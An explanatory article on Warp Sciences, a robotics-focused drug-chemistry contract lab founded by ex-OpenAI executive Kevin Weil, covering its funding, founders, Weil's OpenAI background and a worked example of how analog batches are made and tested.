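# Warp Sciences and its plan to make and test drug compounds with robots in the United States

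## What Warp Sciences is and what it has raised

Warp Sciences is an American start-up that offers to make and test chemical compounds for drug companies and wants robots to do a growing part of the work. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026, and three co-founders announced the company publicly on 22 October 2026. It had raised $215 million from investors, valuing it at $865 million. According to Bloomberg's report of the launch, relayed in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company's aim is an automated laboratory in the United States for a step of drug research that companies have long sent to China, above all to the contractor WuXi AppTec.

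Customers pay Warp to make altered versions of a promising molecule they bring and to measure what each version does. Warp does not look for drugs of its own.

### From a target to a medicine

Research on a new drug usually starts with a target, which is something in the body, most often a protein, that plays a part in a disease. Biologists gather evidence that blocking or boosting the target would help patients. Researchers then look for a molecule that does this. They may run a large collection of existing compounds through an assay, a standard laboratory test that shows, for example, how strongly each compound blocks the protein. They may also design molecules on a computer to fit the protein's shape, and they now use AI models for much of this work. Most compounds do nothing useful. A few have some effect, and after further checks the researchers choose one or a handful to pursue, which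 chemists call leads.

A lead is almost never fit to be a drug. It may work only at doses no patient could take, cause side effects by blocking other proteins, or break down in the liver within minutes. Lead optimization is the stage in which chemists alter the molecule many times to make it stronger, safer and easier for the body to handle. Each altered version, called an analog, keeps most of the structure but changes a piece of it, for example by swapping one atom for another or attaching a small group of atoms at a new position. Stanciuc notes that researchers often make hundreds or thousands of analogs of a single promising molecule.

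The changes can be very small. While developing the leukemia drug imatinib, chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy added one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to their molecule, which stopped it from blocking an enzyme they wanted to leave alone. They also added another ring of atoms, which made the compound dissolve better, so patients could take it by mouth.

The stage is long because its aims conflict. A change that helps a compound bind its target may also make it greasier, and greasy compounds dissolve badly and tend to stick to other proteins. Chemists can predict some of these effects, but not reliably enough to skip the experiment. So they make a batch of analogs, test them, and use the results to choose the next batch, until one compound is good enough on every count to become the development candidate.

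The candidate then goes into safety studies in animals. In the United States, the company next applies to the Food and Drug Administration for permission to give the drug to people. Human trials begin with small groups, mainly to find a safe dose, then move to larger groups of patients to find out whether the drug works. OpenAI put the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years, presumably for the whole series rather than a single trial. Warp's business is entirely in preclinical research, which covers everything before the first human dose.

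Drug companies hand much of this work to contract research organizations (CROs), which do laboratory or clinical work for a fee. Some CROs run human trials, while others do animal studies or employ large teams of chemists who make compounds to order. The customer normally owns the molecules and the results. It also carries the risk, since the CRO is paid even if the compound fails, and usually gets no share of the sales if it succeeds. This arrangement is nearly essential for a small biotechnology company, which can run a drug program without building a laboratory if it has a few experienced people to choose the analogs and a CRO to make them.

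### What Warp sells and what it had in October 2026

Warp is starting as a preclinical contract research organization (CRO) in the United States, according to Kumar (2026) in *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery*, who quotes the company as saying, "We're not developing drugs of our own." Its first service is making analogs for lead optimization. *Warp Sciences Raised $215 Million Before It Had a Product* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that a drug company brings a promising molecule, Warp's chemists make variations and test how they behave, and the customer uses the data to choose a development candidate.

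Warp gives up the profits of a successful medicine by staying out of drug development. In return, it can tell customers that they are not sending their unpublished structures to a direct competitor. Weil told Bloomberg that some drugmakers worry about sharing sensitive data with their Chinese contractors.

The case for a company like Warp rests on the claim that drug research gets stuck at making and testing compounds, rather than designing them. Navin Chaddha is managing partner at Mayfield, a venture capital firm that invested in Warp. In a blog post quoted by Kumar, he argued that AI can design new molecules but that a design becomes useful only when scientists can make it, test it and learn from the result. People without a stake in the company say much the same. O’Shei (2026), in *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery*, writes that designing candidates on a computer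 cluster is fast, while finding out whether they work still depends on manual chemistry, and that a model's ability to propose structures rarely limits discovery. If that is right, better design software alone would mostly add to the backlog of compounds waiting to be made and tested.

Warp had about 20 employees at its launch and had already bought robotic arms and AI chips, Stanciuc reports. Nexithon Technologies places Warp's laboratory in South San Francisco, which has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies. The purchases show that Warp has begun to spend on automation, but not that a robot arm in the laboratory has yet made a compound that a customer would accept.

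The rest is still planned. Warp's chemists are to wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves while they work, and the recordings will help train the company's own AI models. Descriptions of the plan differ on how much the robots will do. Stanciuc writes of a "fully automated lab", whereas Chaddha, as paraphrased by Kumar, describes labs built for increasing automation. Nexithon Technologies expects robots to take on more of the synthesis and testing over time while people supervise the exceptions. A laboratory that needs a chemist on call for every blocked needle would have a much higher wage bill than one that does not. The more cautious descriptions fit Warp better, because it is still collecting recordings of people.

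Warp named no customer at the launch. This is weak evidence that it had none, because drug companies often ask their contractors to keep orders confidential and Warp had been public for only days. The absence of a named customer would mean more after a year, by which time a laboratory that does good work can usually find at least one customer willing to be named. A repeat customer with a larger order would be better evidence than any demonstration of a robot. By early December 2026 Warp appears to have announced no customers, senior hires or experimental results. O'Shei's account of 2 November describes only what the company plans to do. He proposes a fair test of whether its machines can reliably carry out syntheses of several steps, at a cost per compound that competes with chemists working by hand overseas.

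### The founders

Weil, the chief executive, was OpenAI's chief product officer before he ran its science unit. His three co-founders cover AI research, data and operations, and chemistry.

Manohar Paluri, one of Warp's founders, was a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, and earlier a founding member of FAIR, the company's older AI research laboratory. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup* that he left Meta to start Warp. Warp wants to train its own models, and of its founders, Paluri has the career closest to that work.

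DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, was the first US Chief Data Scientist, a White House post, and later a founding executive at the health insurer Devoted Health. There he helped build a company in a heavily regulated part of health care, though insurance is very different from laboratory chemistry.

Sol Reisberg, the chemist, was a medicinal chemistry leader at the biotechnology company Terremoto Biosciences. Nexithon Technologies lists him as Warp's chief scientific officer. Medicinal chemists decide which analogs to make and work out how to make them, so Reisberg knows the service from the buyer's side. He has spoken about how much more small US laboratories charge than overseas ones, which is the markup Warp promises to remove.

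O'Shei writes that "medicinal chemists" were among the founders, but Reisberg is the only one of the four with that background. Chaddha calls the founding team "exceptional", though he is an investor. The mix of backgrounds suits Warp's plan to build the company around models and robots. But the robots cannot yet do the work, so the quality of the first orders will depend mostly on Reisberg and the bench chemists he can hire.

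### The money

Warp itself supplied the figures for the size of the round and the valuation. Weil announced the financing on the social network X, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前科学负责人创办Warp Sciences，融资2.15亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Nexithon Technologies describes it as a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large sale of shares to venture capital firms.

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and a lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept. IVP, Premji Invest and Lux Capital also invested. The Turkish technology site Webrazzi's *Yapay zeka destekli ilaç geliştirme girişimi Warp, 215 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026) adds Mayfield and Menlo Ventures, and Nexithon Technologies also names Conviction and 01 Advisors. Among the individual investors were OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar; Brian Armstrong, who runs the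 cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase; and LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman. OpenAI itself is not among the named investors in Warp, which is a former OpenAI executive's company.

The $865 million is a post-money valuation, meaning that it includes the $215 million just raised. The new money is 24.9% of that total, so the new investors bought about a quarter of the company, assuming that all of the money went into new shares at the same price. Before the investment, they valued Warp, including its people, equipment and plan, at $650 million.

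The investors paid $215 million for a quarter of Warp, and the $650 million valuation applies the same price to every other share. This method tends to overstate a start-up's value, because venture investors usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff if the company is sold for a low price. An ordinary share in Warp is therefore probably worth less than the valuation implies.

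Demand for the shares seems to have been strong, though investors did not bid the price up very far. According to Nexithon Technologies, the data company Dealroom had reported that Weil was looking for about $150 million at a valuation above $750 million. He raised $65 million more than that, at a valuation up to $115 million higher. If the earlier valuation also included the new money, more than half of the increase is the additional cash, and the value put on the business itself rose by at most $50 million, from about $600 million to $650 million.

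Warp Sciences had about 20 employees in October, so the round comes to roughly $10.75 million per employee. Even at a generous estimate of $500,000 a year each, paying that staff would take more than 20 years to use up the money. Most of it must be meant for laboratory space, instruments, computing and a much larger staff, and a chemistry laboratory has to pay for much of that before it can bill its first customer.

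Whether Warp's valuation makes sense depends on what sort of company it becomes. Chai Discovery, which builds models that predict molecular structures, raised $400 million in July 2026, so Warp's round is large but not unheard of for an AI company in drug research. Nexithon Technologies argue that Warp is better compared with other CROs, which sell skilled labor and whose profits depend on keeping their chemists busy and not losing a big customer. If robots take over much of the bench work, Warp can make more compounds without hiring in proportion and keep more of each fee. Otherwise, it is an expensive chemistry laboratory with about 20 people and a lot of equipment. An investor who hopes to triple their money needs Warp to eventually be worth about $2.6 billion, or more if it sells further shares. A laboratory that still works mostly by hand seems unlikely to reach that value.

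## How Kevin Weil went from OpenAI's science unit to a chemistry laboratory

Kevin Weil spent most of his career deciding what consumer software should do. He went to graduate school to become a high-energy physicist but left for start-ups. He later led product teams at Twitter, Instagram and Facebook, choosing what to build next and getting engineers and designers to build it.

His last job before OpenAI was closer to what Warp wants to do. He was president of product and business at Planet Labs, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Ex-Nextdoor CEO Sarah Friar as CFO, Kevin Weil as CPO*. Planet Labs sells photographs of the Earth that its own satellites take. Warp, like Planet Labs, has to pay for machines that collect data about the physical world before it has anything to sell. But Planet Labs can sell one photograph to many customers, whereas a drug company that pays for a compound normally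 expects to keep the results to itself.

OpenAI (2024) announced Weil as its chief product officer on 10 June 2024. In the same post, it introduced Sarah Friar, who later invested in Warp, as chief financial officer. Maginative reported that Weil's job was to turn OpenAI's research into products. He held the position for about 15 months.

### OpenAI for Science and Prism

On 2 September 2025, Weil (2025) announced on X that he was starting a group at OpenAI called OpenAI for Science. He wanted it to build "the next great scientific instrument", an AI platform that speeds up discovery. He planned to hire a small team of academics who were leaders in their fields, already convinced of AI's promise and good at explaining science. They would work with a few AI researchers to prove that models were ready to speed up fundamental research.

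Weil also joined OpenAI's synthetic data team to learn AI research, and the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck was one of his mentors. Synthetic data is training material that computers generate. Warp is meant to collect measurements from real experiments, because Weil thinks AI models lack them.

Little in the announcement suggested laboratory work. Weil gave four examples of what OpenAI's models could do for science, two of them purely theoretical. GPT-5 Pro had improved a mathematical bound in one of Bubeck's papers by 50% in 17 minutes, and GPT-5 had outlined proofs for a paper on quantum field theory. In the third example, a custom model had designed improved versions of proteins related to stem cells, in joint work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences.

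The fourth example shows most clearly that AI sped up the analysis but not the laboratory work before and after it. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had given GPT-5 a spreadsheet of nearly 1,300 small molecules measured in 150 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people. He said it did a better job in under five minutes than his team had done in more than a month. But the model needed data from 250 sets of samples that someone had already collected and measured, and its answer included a list of new laboratory experiments to check its ideas.

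The unit's best-known product was also software. On 27 January 2026, OpenAI launched Prism, a free workspace where scientists could write and collaborate on research with help from its GPT-5.2 model (*Introducing Prism*, 2026). Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could use it, with no limit on projects or collaborators. Prism could help a chemist write up an experiment but could not run it.

### Leaving OpenAI

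Weil left on Friday 17 April 2026. "Today is my last day at OpenAI," he wrote, "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams." The unit had existed for seven and a half months. OpenAI was moving the unit's staff into product, research and infrastructure teams, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*. Weil did not explain whether he left because of the break-up or had already decided to go.

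OpenAI was also winding down Prism, less than three months after its launch. Its team of roughly ten people moved to the group behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company planned to build Prism's features into the Codex desktop app. A spokesperson told WIRED that the changes were part of an effort to unify the company's business and product strategy. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* describes a plan to combine several products, including Prism and the Atlas web browser, into one "super app".

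The science unit was one of several projects that OpenAI cut that spring. OpenAI's leaders called such projects "side quests", according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The largest was the video generator Sora, which cost about $1 million a day to run and had fewer than 500,000 users left. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on coding and on sales to businesses, where Anthropic was gaining on it, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sora's head, Bill Peebles, left on the same day as Weil, as did Srinivas Narayanan, the technology chief for business applications. Fortune (2026) lists more senior departures in June and August. Because so many executives were leaving, Weil's exit is weak evidence of how good the science unit was.

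The Next Web calls "decentralized" a euphemism for dismantling, which is fair because the unit no longer exists. OpenAI continued to work on science, however. It released GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life sciences research, within about a day of Weil's departure. On 15 November it launched a science blog with the post *Our new blog for science*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026), the results it listed include a September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

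One of the biology results looks much like Unutmaz's. Researchers working with the company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research had thousands of AI agents running on GPT-Rosalind analyze existing experimental data from millions of mouse brain cells. In 32 minutes, the agents produced possible biological mechanisms for scientists to test. More than a year after Weil's first announcement, the models were much stronger but still depended on laboratories to supply data and test their results. This supports his view that experiments hold biology back, but an AI company does not necessarily need its own laboratory. OpenAI gets its models into biology by working with scientists who already have the data and equipment.

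### Turning to robotic laboratories

Weil described laboratories at length in a talk to start-up founders, probably before he left OpenAI. A program run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote up the talk as *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery* (a16z speedrun). The write-up is undated but introduces him as OpenAI's vice president of science, which suggests he gave the talk before 17 April. The firm posted what appears to be a recording of the talk on 26 June as *AI Is Crossing the Frontier of Human Knowledge* (Weil, 2026).

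In the talk, Weil described a model that reasons about a problem, perhaps runs a simulation to improve the design of an experiment, and then sends the experiment to a large number of robotic laboratories. The model uses the results to choose the next experiment. Engineers call this a closed loop. Weil distinguished the quick loops, in which the model only reasons and simulates, from the longer ones "that go through the real world". Robots could run the longer loops 24 hours a day, he said, and adding laboratories would increase the number of experiments. Graduate students would no longer have to spend their days moving liquids between tubes.

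He thought this was close. He pointed out that robotic laboratories already existed and that models were already solving open problems in mathematics. His rule of thumb was that models at first cannot do a task at all, then manage it 5 or 10% of the time, and six to twelve months later do it well enough that he would always use them for it. He put frontier science in the middle stage.

Starting a company before the robots are any good, as Weil has done, makes sense if laboratory work follows the same rule, but it may well not. Models improved quickly at coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check an attempt in seconds and try again at almost no cost. A failed reaction uses up chemicals, often takes all night, and leaves glassware to clean. Robots will probably improve at chemistry too, but six to twelve months seems optimistic.

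Warp is also much narrower than what Weil had described. He had talked about new materials, fusion power and personalized medicine, with a model deciding which experiments to run. Warp has chosen only lead optimization, and people will do much of the early work. In October Weil was more cautious about AI with Bloomberg than he had been, by Stanciuc's account, with the founders. He said models were "not yet changing the world" in this field as they were in software and mathematics, and he blamed a lack of experimental data. Before he left OpenAI, he had mainly described laboratories as places to test models' ideas. By October he also described them as a source of data for training the models.

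### Raising money for the new company

In July, Weil joined the board of Stoke Space, which makes reusable rockets. By August, reporters knew that he was also raising money for a start-up. He was seeking at least $150 million at a valuation of at least $750 million, according to *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026), a 12 August article that draws on Business Insider and TechCrunch. The start-up had no public name, and almost nothing was known about what it would do.

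Ten weeks later he announced the larger round, from Lightspeed and, by Nexithon Technologies' count, eighteen other investors. The round exceeded his minimum, but he may not have raised much more than he had hoped for. Founders often ask for an amount they are confident of getting, since beating a target looks better than missing it.

In August, Sunil cited TechCrunch as reporting that Weil had pitched the start-up as a way to gather scientific data for AI models. By October, it was described as a contract laboratory that makes compounds for drug companies. The two descriptions are compatible, because making each compound can also produce chemistry data for training models. Customers would then pay for much of the data collection, which is better for investors than spending their $215 million on experiments that no customer has ordered.

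The two aims can still conflict. If Weil only wanted data, he could choose the reactions most useful for training a model, including many that were likely to fail. But a contractor has to deliver the compound its customer ordered by the agreed date, and the customer may refuse to let anyone else learn from the results. How Warp handles this conflict will show whether it is mainly a data company or mainly a chemistry service. The August pitch suggests that data was Weil's first aim.

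Reports also disagreed about what to call the round. August reports called it a seed round, the usual name for a start-up's first money from investors, but in October Nexithon Technologies called it a Series A, which normally comes next. Both names probably refer to the same sale of shares, since Warp does not appear to have announced an earlier round. The label matters little at this size, because some AI companies now raise hundreds of millions of dollars in seed rounds, which were once small sums to test an idea.

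### Others who left to start science companies

Weil was one of several prominent people who left AI companies to work on science. Liam Fedus, a vice president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google Brain, founded Periodic Labs and announced a $300 million seed round in September 2025, according to Bort (2025), in *Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*. Periodic is the closest parallel to Warp. Its robotic laboratories run thousands of experiments to make data for its own models, according to gentic.news's summary of a Forbes report, but it is looking for new materials such as superconductors, not selling a service to drug companies. It was later in advanced talks to raise more than $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, according to PulseAugur's *Periodic Labs raises $500M at $7.5B valuation for AI scientist*, whose title treats the deal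 as done. Two former Anthropic researchers, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, lead Mirendil, which is building models for long scientific reasoning and experiments run on computers, according to Aigazine. They were in talks to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi reported in *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation*. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was seeking $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug discovery company that had no name or product, according to Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*. Discovery Loop, which the longtime Google engineer Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August, raised the largest seed round of the group, $1.2 billion for AI in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean (2026) announced it on 2 December in *Our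 Seed Round*, and the investors included Lightspeed, which led Warp's round. Warp's valuation is lower than those Mirendil and Wang sought for about the same amount of money. Investors may value a contract laboratory less than a company that hopes to own its discoveries.

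## Making and testing one batch of analogs by hand

Warp's first customers will mostly be paying for work that chemists already do by hand. Chemists call each round of choosing, making and testing analogs a design-make-test cycle. One round can take four to six weeks, according to Bio-IT World's *Building a Tech-Enabled Drug Discovery Pipeline at AstraZeneca* (2022). In *toward accelerating dmt cycle with ai*, the blogger seongokryu splits a typical round into 2 days of design, 21 of making and 10 of testing. The 33-day total fits AstraZeneca's range, though the blog draws partly on AstraZeneca's timelines.

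Suppose a small biotechnology company has a lead that blocks its target protein but dissolves poorly and breaks down quickly in the liver. The molecule has a central core with a flat ring on one side and an amine, a small group built around a nitrogen atom, on the other. The company orders 100 analogs, each with a different ring and a different amine.

### Choosing the analogs and getting the ingredients

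Chemists start from guesses about what is wrong with the lead. Adding a nitrogen atom to a ring may help the compound dissolve, and a fluorine atom may block the spot where liver enzymes attack. Software helps rank the candidates, for example by how strongly each should bind the target. But *Incorporating Synthetic Accessibility in Drug Design* (Raghavan, Rago and colleagues, 2024), a study of 15 years of records at the drug company AbbVie, reports that chemists do not explicitly consider how likely each synthesis is to work when they choose a set of analogs. Chemists learn little from easily made analogs that are nearly the same, but if they choose more ambitious ones, so many syntheses may fail that too few compounds are left to compare.

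The chemist then plans a route to each analog by working backwards from the finished molecule, looking for bonds that a reliable reaction could form. In the example, the core comes with a bromine atom on one side and an ester, a masked form of an acid, on the other. The first reaction is a Suzuki coupling, which uses a palladium catalyst to replace the bromine with the new ring. The second turns the ester into a free acid, and the third joins the acid to the amine. Planning takes hours if someone has published a similar route and days otherwise. Even a sensible plan can fail because another part of the molecule reacts first.

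Three steps is a short route. *Query Matters* gives three as the usual minimum for a new compound and about six as the average. It also says one day per step is a significant underestimate when chemists have to search for a route or for conditions that work.

To avoid repeating every step for every analog, chemists make one large portion of a shared intermediate when they can, divide it among many vials and add a different building block to each. A team seeking compounds that block the salt-inducible kinases, a family of enzymes, did this in *Structure–Activity Relationship Studies*. They made the intermediate in several steps, then ran Suzuki couplings with 24 building blocks side by side at 90 °C for 23 hours. Each vial held about 0.02 millimoles of the scarcer ingredient, enough for roughly 8 milligrams of a typical drug-sized molecule if nothing was wasted.

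Such a batch varies only one side of the molecule. The company in the example wants to change both sides at once, so its chemists have to take every analog through all three steps.

Ordering the building blocks can take longer than any of the reactions. Suppliers can ship chemicals they have in stock within days, but those that come from overseas or have to be made first can take weeks. Even a chemical already on the shelf may be too impure to use. GSK's chemists checked 1,073 amines from the company's own collection and had to discard 54 for that reason, according to *A direct-to-biology high-throughput chemistry approach to reactive fragment screening*.

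### Why chemists rely on a few reactions

Brown and Boström (2016), the standard count of the reactions that medicinal chemists use, compared papers from 1984 and 2014. Five reactions made up over half of the total, according to Fisher Scientific's *Five of the Most Useful Transformations in Modern Organic Synthesis*. Most of the common reactions of 1984 were still common in 2014. The only reaction type that had become common since was cross-coupling between carbon atoms, which includes the Suzuki reaction. Chemists were also forming more amide bonds, which join an acid to an amine.

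About a third of the compounds that AstraZeneca's chemists had made as screening candidates came from amide couplings, according to Chemistry World's *Fancy new reactions don’t necessarily make more diverse compounds*. *Docking 14 Million Virtual Isoquinuclidines against the μ and κ Opioid Receptors* reports that amide couplings account for 71.4% of the reactions in the catalog of Enamine, a supplier that offers to make any of 5.4 billion compounds on demand.

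Amide coupling is popular because it usually works. A coupling agent activates the acid, the amine attacks it, and most other parts of the two molecules stay as they were. Chemists can therefore use nearly the same procedure for very different acids and amines. They also expect most analogs to perform poorly in the assays, so they would rather not spend a week on each. Because so many chemists use the reaction, suppliers can profit from developing new amines for it, which gives chemists more reason to use it.

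AstraZeneca's chemists tested whether this habit produces dull, similar molecules by comparing 10,000 of their amides with 10,000 compounds from other bond-forming reactions. The amides were slightly more complex, and fewer of them matched known compounds. Chemistry World attributes this to the growing range of amines for sale. The result is encouraging for a laboratory like Warp's, because a machine that ran only a few reactions could still make a wide variety of compounds if it had enough building blocks.

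Other reactions are harder to make routine. Many need a metal catalyst, but the nitrogen and sulfur atoms that help a drug bind to its target can also bind to the metal and stop it from working, so a catalyst that works for one analog may fail for the next. Merck's chemists reviewed 2,149 reactions that used a metal to join carbon to nitrogen in the last steps of making complicated leads, and found that 55% gave no product, according to Science in the Classroom's *High-throughput screening of drug leads*, an annotated version of a Merck paper.

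Sources disagree about how much the Suzuki coupling depends on reaction conditions. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests for AI models, describes its outcome as highly sensitive to the catalyst and conditions. Raghavan and colleagues expected conditions to matter less, because the Suzuki is known as the most forgiving of the metal-catalyzed couplings. AbbVie's chemists used one of five palladium catalysts in more than 80% of their Suzuki attempts, but about a third of all their attempts at the reaction failed. Both views make sense if a few standard recipes work for most building blocks and the rest need their own.

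### Running the reaction and cleaning up the product

A chemist may spend an hour setting up an amide coupling and then leave it overnight. In a typical procedure from *Scaffold Hopping Provides Liver X Receptor Agonist*, the chemist dissolves the acid and a coupling agent in dry solvent under argon, slowly adds the amine, and stirs the mixture for 15 hours. The chemist then adds ammonia solution, shakes the mixture three times with another solvent to extract the product, dries the extract, boils off the solvent, and purifies what is left on a column of silica.

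Columns separate compounds because some stick to the packing more than others and come out later. AbbVie's chemists use high-performance liquid chromatography, a high-pressure version of this, with a detector that recognizes the product by its mass. Modern instruments separate compounds well. The slow part is now preparing, handling and moving samples around the instruments, according to the engineering consultancy TTP's *Accelerating DMTA*. A purification can fail if an impurity comes out at the same time as the product, or if too little product is left.

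A reaction doesn't need a high yield at this stage. Most of AbbVie's successful Suzuki reactions gave 10–40% of the possible product. At those yields, a vial that could give at most 8 milligrams would give roughly 1 to 3, which is enough for a first set of assays but perhaps not for a repeat.

Some groups skip purification and test the crude mixture, an approach called direct-to-biology. It saves days but works only with very clean reactions, and half of these campaigns use amide formation, according to *Direct‐to‐Biology*.

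Chemists then have to show that they made the right compound. A mass spectrometer measures its molecular weight, which rules out most mistakes but cannot distinguish two molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance to tell those apart, because it shows how the atoms connect. These checks usually take minutes per compound, plus time in the queue.

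Quick checks can also reject good compounds. GSK's chemists tried one reaction on their amines without purifying the products, and could judge the outcome in 980 cases. At first, only 626 passed the check, which required the product to make up more than 80% of the mixture. After looking into the failures, the chemists rescued 227 of them, nearly two thirds.

### How many of the 100 designs survive

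If each of the three reactions in the example succeeds 80% of the time, 80 of the 100 designs get through the Suzuki coupling, 64 get through the second step, and about 51 get through the third (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2). By then the chemists have run 244 reactions, nearly five for every compound they can deliver. O'Shei's proposed test for Warp's machines, whether they can reliably carry out syntheses of several steps, is demanding because more compounds are lost at each step.

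Published success rates vary widely, partly because companies count success differently. Neves, McClure and colleagues (2023), in *Global reactivity models are impactful in industrial synthesis applications*, count any reaction at the drug company Janssen that yielded at least 5% as a success. AbbVie counts only reactions that gave its chemists enough pure compound to test. Wilson, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Design of the Global Health chemical diversity library v2*, report on whole compounds instead of single reactions. They had ordered 30,000 new compounds from Enamine for infectious disease research.

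| Source | What the chemists made | Share that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science in the Classroom | Carbon–nitrogen couplings in the last steps toward Merck's leads | 45% | Any product at all |
| Raghavan and colleagues | Suzuki couplings at AbbVie | About 68% | Enough pure compound to test |
| Neves and colleagues | 750,000 reactions from Janssen's notebooks | 76% | A yield of at least 5% |
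| Wilson and colleagues | New compounds from Enamine, 70% of them by simple one- or two-step routes | 81.7% | A finished compound |

If all three steps succeeded at AbbVie's Suzuki rate, the 100 designs would give only 31 compounds. The success rate was higher in *Click Chemistry-Enabled Parallel Synthesis of N-Acyl Sulfonamides*, in which chemists made 186 of 247 compounds by a two-step sequence, or about 87% per step. Three steps at that rate would turn 100 designs into 65 compounds. So 80% is a fair middle value, though probably high for complicated molecules.

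Enamine did better than this evidence would suggest for a whole compound, but it had an easier job. The buyers picked their 30,000 compounds from a list of 4.5 billion that Enamine already thought it could make, and named 15,000 reserves to replace the failures. A company improving one lead has far less freedom to swap a difficult analog for an easy one.

When a reaction fails to make an analog, chemists can try again under different conditions. In *Automated stopped-flow library synthesis for rapid optimisation and machine learning directed experimentation*, researchers attempted 25 amide couplings under a range of conditions. The worst single set of conditions gave 4 of the 25 products and the best gave 18, but by adjusting the conditions for each compound they made all 25. Merck's chemists attempted a harder set of 96 couplings. They made 54 of the products at the first attempt and another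 21 after screening many conditions on tiny amounts of material.

In the example, if the chemists retried every failed reaction and half of the retries worked, the success rate per step would rise to 90% and the number of compounds would rise from 51 to 73. The retries would also take extra days and use more of the intermediates. The chemists could instead vary only the last step. If they made a single acid and joined it to 100 different amines, they would lose about 20 designs instead of 49, but they would learn nothing about the ring.

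### The analogs that go missing

Unusual designs fail more often, so the 51 survivors are not a fair sample of what the chemist wanted to try. This makes losing half of the designs more harmful than if the losses were random. Many of the unusual designs are unusual because they are polar, meaning that their electric charge is unevenly spread, which usually helps them dissolve in water.

Foley, Nelson and Marsden (2016), in *Evaluating New Chemistry to Drive Molecular Discovery*, describe a strong link between polar ingredients and failed reactions in this kind of batch. Sometimes the reaction fails, and sometimes the purification does. A very polar product may stay in the water that the chemist throws away. The compounds that chemists obtain are therefore greasier on average than the ones on the list. This effect is called "logP drift" because logP is the usual measure of greasiness. For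 example, AbbVie's records show that its chemists often ask for 2-thiazoles, small rings containing nitrogen and sulfur, but these are poor ingredients for a Suzuki coupling.

Suppose 80 of the 100 designs are ordinary and succeed 85% of the time at each step, while the other 20 have unusual polar rings and succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate at the first step is still 80%. But after three steps the chemists have about 49 ordinary compounds and only 4 unusual ones, so the share with polar rings has fallen from a fifth to about a twelfth.

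Suppose that five of the 20 polar designs would have solved the lead's problems. On average the chemists make one of the five, and there is roughly a 30% chance that they make none. If they make none, they could see nothing promising among the polar compounds and reasonably go back to greasier ones, which would be a mistake because the lead already dissolves badly. The Merck paper raises the same worry about drug research in general.

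A laboratory can limit the damage by spending its second attempts on the unusual designs first. It will then make fewer compounds for the same effort, because those designs are the most likely to fail again, so a contractor paid per compound has little reason to do this unless its customers ask.

### Measuring the compounds and choosing the next ones

The remaining compounds go to biologists, who usually measure strength first. They mix the target protein with a compound at a series of concentrations and find the concentration that blocks half of the protein's activity. The lower that concentration, the stronger the compound. They test selectivity in the same way, using related proteins that the drug should not affect. To measure solubility, they shake the compound in salt water, filter off the solid and see how much has dissolved. To measure breakdown in the liver, they add the compound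 to liver enzymes and measure how much remains after set times. Teams usually have to choose how many compounds to put through every test, and many run the later tests only on the stronger half.

These assays can give misleading results. A compound that does not dissolve properly looks weaker than it is. Traces of a metal catalyst can make an inactive compound look active, so Enamine treated the relevant compounds with materials that soak up metal. The buyers then ran 88 compounds, most of them from metal-catalyzed reactions, through an assay very sensitive to metals. Only two gave even a weak signal, which suggests the treatment worked.

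*Query Matters* reports that large drug companies usually get results from their own laboratories within a week, and that outside laboratories can take much longer. People in the industry disagree about whether making or testing compounds causes more of the delay. IPT's *Cluster Synthesis* reports that scientists at Roche call synthesis the main bottleneck, especially for complex molecules. According to Drug Target Review, synthesis often outpaces testing. At the same company, a plate of 50 simple amides may wait to be tested while biologists wait a month for a molecule that takes eight steps to make.

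The chemist then looks for patterns in the results. For example, one ring may have made the compound dissolve better and one amine may have slowed its breakdown by liver enzymes, so the next batch should combine them. The two effects may not add up, and finding out takes another cycle. Chemists under time pressure often begin the next batch before all the results are in. This saves about a week, but they may lose that time making analogs that the missing results would have ruled out.

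### Judging a finished batch

A client who has paid for 100 analogs will first count how many arrived. That count means little unless both sides agreed beforehand whether substitutes are allowed. Almost one in five syntheses for Enamine's library failed, but the buyers still received all 30,000 compounds because reserve compounds replaced the failed ones. This suited the buyers, who wanted variety. A company with a specific question about its lead compound should count only the compounds on its original list, and count the difficult ones separately.

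Days to delivery also depend on when the contractor starts counting, which may be when the building blocks arrive rather than when the client places the order. An average can hide long delays for some compounds. If 45 compounds arrive in three weeks and the six most interesting take eight, the client has to decide whether to start the next round without them.

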